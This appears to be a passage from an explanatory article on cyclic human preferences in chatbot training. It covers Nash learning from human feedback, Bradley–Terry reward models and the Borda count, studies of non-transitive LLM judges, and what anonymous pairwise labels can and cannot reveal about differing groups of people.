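A model of the cycle doesn't settle which response a chatbot should give. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each response to a prompt. The aim is to find the π that achieves

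max over π of min over π′ of p(π ≻ π′)

where p(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. In the cycle, the win probabilities are:

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Always B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Always C | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Each a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A policy that gives A, B and C equally often is the only one that no response beats more than half the time. Any other policy, including one that always gives the same response, loses to at least one of the three. For example, a policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each loses to C 54% of the time.

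Ordinary reward training would not produce this mixture. Because the Bradley–Terry scores are equal and training penalises departures from the starting model, the model would keep its original response probabilities. If it began by giving A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, it would continue to do so, and C would beat it 64% of the time. Maximising the win rate against a fixed anchor doesn't work either, because the best reply depends on the anchor. C is the best reply to A, A to B, and B to C.

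Even when A, B and C form a cycle, the Nash policy always gives D if a majority prefers D to each of them. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the policy mixes responses only when no response beats every other by a majority. They present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but if 51% of people prefer D to everything else, the other 49% also get D every time.

Even in the cycle, the equal mixture gives Ana her favourite response only a third of the time. A chatbot that adapted to each user could give each person their favourite, and would beat the equal mixture 83% of the time. To build one, a developer has to know that the cycle comes from three kinds of people.

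### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. This would be the rate in real populations only if every mixture were equally likely. They also prove that, with at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Their proof assumes that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, under which the preference probabilities in the whole population fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance, so the theorem doesn't show that people's average preferences are cyclic.

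Single labels can also form a cycle by chance. If all three pairs are even, one label per pair forms a cycle a quarter of the time. With the probabilities of 2/3 from the example, it happens a third of the time. Only repeated labels can reliably distinguish even pairs from a real cycle, and people have rarely labelled all three pairs of the same responses enough times, so most measurements concern models.

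*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports violations of transitivity for 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that such counts treat slight and severe violations alike. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, a 49% chance that it prefers A to C counts as a violation just as a 0% chance does. The paper therefore also measures the size of each deviation. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to fix the problem with six different prompt templates helped little.

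Stronger models seem to have fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models' choices between questions from Quora and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Position bias explains some of the cycles. A model that always picks the first option would choose A from A–B, B from B–C and C from C–A. Leaving out the models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. The rank correlation among the 14 remaining models was −0.43, which could be due to chance.

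Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain such inconsistencies. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items on each of four tasks, which covered jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. If each item had one score plus independent noise, and A usually beat B while B usually beat C, then A would beat C at least as often as A beat B, and at least as often as B beat C. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every case, even when the wording and order were fixed.

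A judge can break the rule without a cycle, for example by preferring A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 65% of the time. But some violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several consistent rankings. A mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models often predicted choices on unseen pairs better than a single one. For the human version of the car dilemmas, the mixture had three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, favored high-status people such as doctors and executives.

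A mixture of rankings can reflect confusion rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, even though city populations are matters of fact. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could produce similar patterns, and they have no independent evidence that a model contains separate rankings.

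### Bradley–Terry as an approximation

Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork dataset of 40 million pairs, defend the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to noisy and partly cyclic labels. They see cycles mainly as clusters of inconsistent labels on similar prompts and responses, and they filter the data to correct or down-weight those labels. This makes sense if the inconsistencies are mistakes, but it could erase a real difference in taste if applied to Ana, Ben and Cleo's labels.

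Other arguments for the approximation are stronger. With one label per pair, a developer has to share information between comparisons, and a single score is a simple way to do this. Equal scores also summarize the cycle reasonably well, because it gives no response an advantage. The small gain from the General Preference Model at 8 billion parameters suggests that cycles only slightly reduce the performance of ordinary reward models on current tests.

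As with Arena's ratings, the scores still rank responses by average win probability when the model is wrong, provided every pair appears equally often. This way of ranking is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO follows the same rule when people's preferences differ.

The Borda count can contradict a majority even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the Nash policy always gives A. But B beats C every time, so its average win probability is 70%, compared with 60% for A, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. Choosing B is defensible because nobody ranks it last, but a developer who wants the response that beats each of the others needs a different rule.

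### What anonymous pairs can't reveal

Without names, the labels for A and B in the cycle show only that A wins two thirds of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such labels identify the average preference but neither how far people consistently differ nor how many have no preference. Three populations with the same average illustrate this:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People with no preference |
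|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cleo | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Identical people who each choose A two thirds of the time | 44% | 44% | 0% |
| A third always choose A, and the rest toss a coin | 44% | 33% | 67% |

Asking the same person twice separates the first two populations, and letting people decline to choose reveals the third. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the first two columns is exactly half the variance across people in their average answers, counting a choice of A as 1 and B as −1. The result assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their lasting preference, so someone who remembers their first answer will look too consistent. The paper's experiments use only simulated labels.

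Collecting more labels on one pair doesn't show how a person's choices on different pairs are related. Suppose half of one population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so we can't distinguish the populations from anonymous labels, however many we collect. But a developer who could offer two chatbots should have them give A and C to the first population, and A and B to the second, so that everyone can get their first choice.

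For this reason, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for collecting preferences among three responses. In the example, asking each person for their favourite of the three would distinguish the populations. Recording who gave each label and asking the same people about several pairs would also distinguish them.

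With strong assumptions, it is sometimes possible to recover groups from anonymous pairs. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies populations with two types of people, each following their own Bradley–Terry model. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, if there are at least five responses, labels on every pair determine both sets of scores, except in rare special cases. Four responses are too few because their six pairs give only six preference probabilities for seven unknowns, which are three free scores for each type and the relative size of the two types. Five responses give ten probabilities for nine unknowns.

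These conditions are hard to meet with chatbot data. The number of groups has to be known, each group has to fit the Bradley–Terry model, and all ten pairs need enough labels to estimate their probabilities precisely. Most datasets have two to four responses per prompt and one label per pair. A model can share information across prompts, but this requires the assumption that the same groups and tastes recur.

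A developer also can't calculate the average of people's scores from anonymous labels. If half the population gives A a lead of 4 over B and the other half gives B a lead of 1 over A, A's average lead is 1.5, and it wins about 63% of the labels. A would win the same share if everyone gave it a lead of 0.51. To weigh one group's strong preference against another's mild one, the developer needs to know who gave which labels or how strongly they felt.
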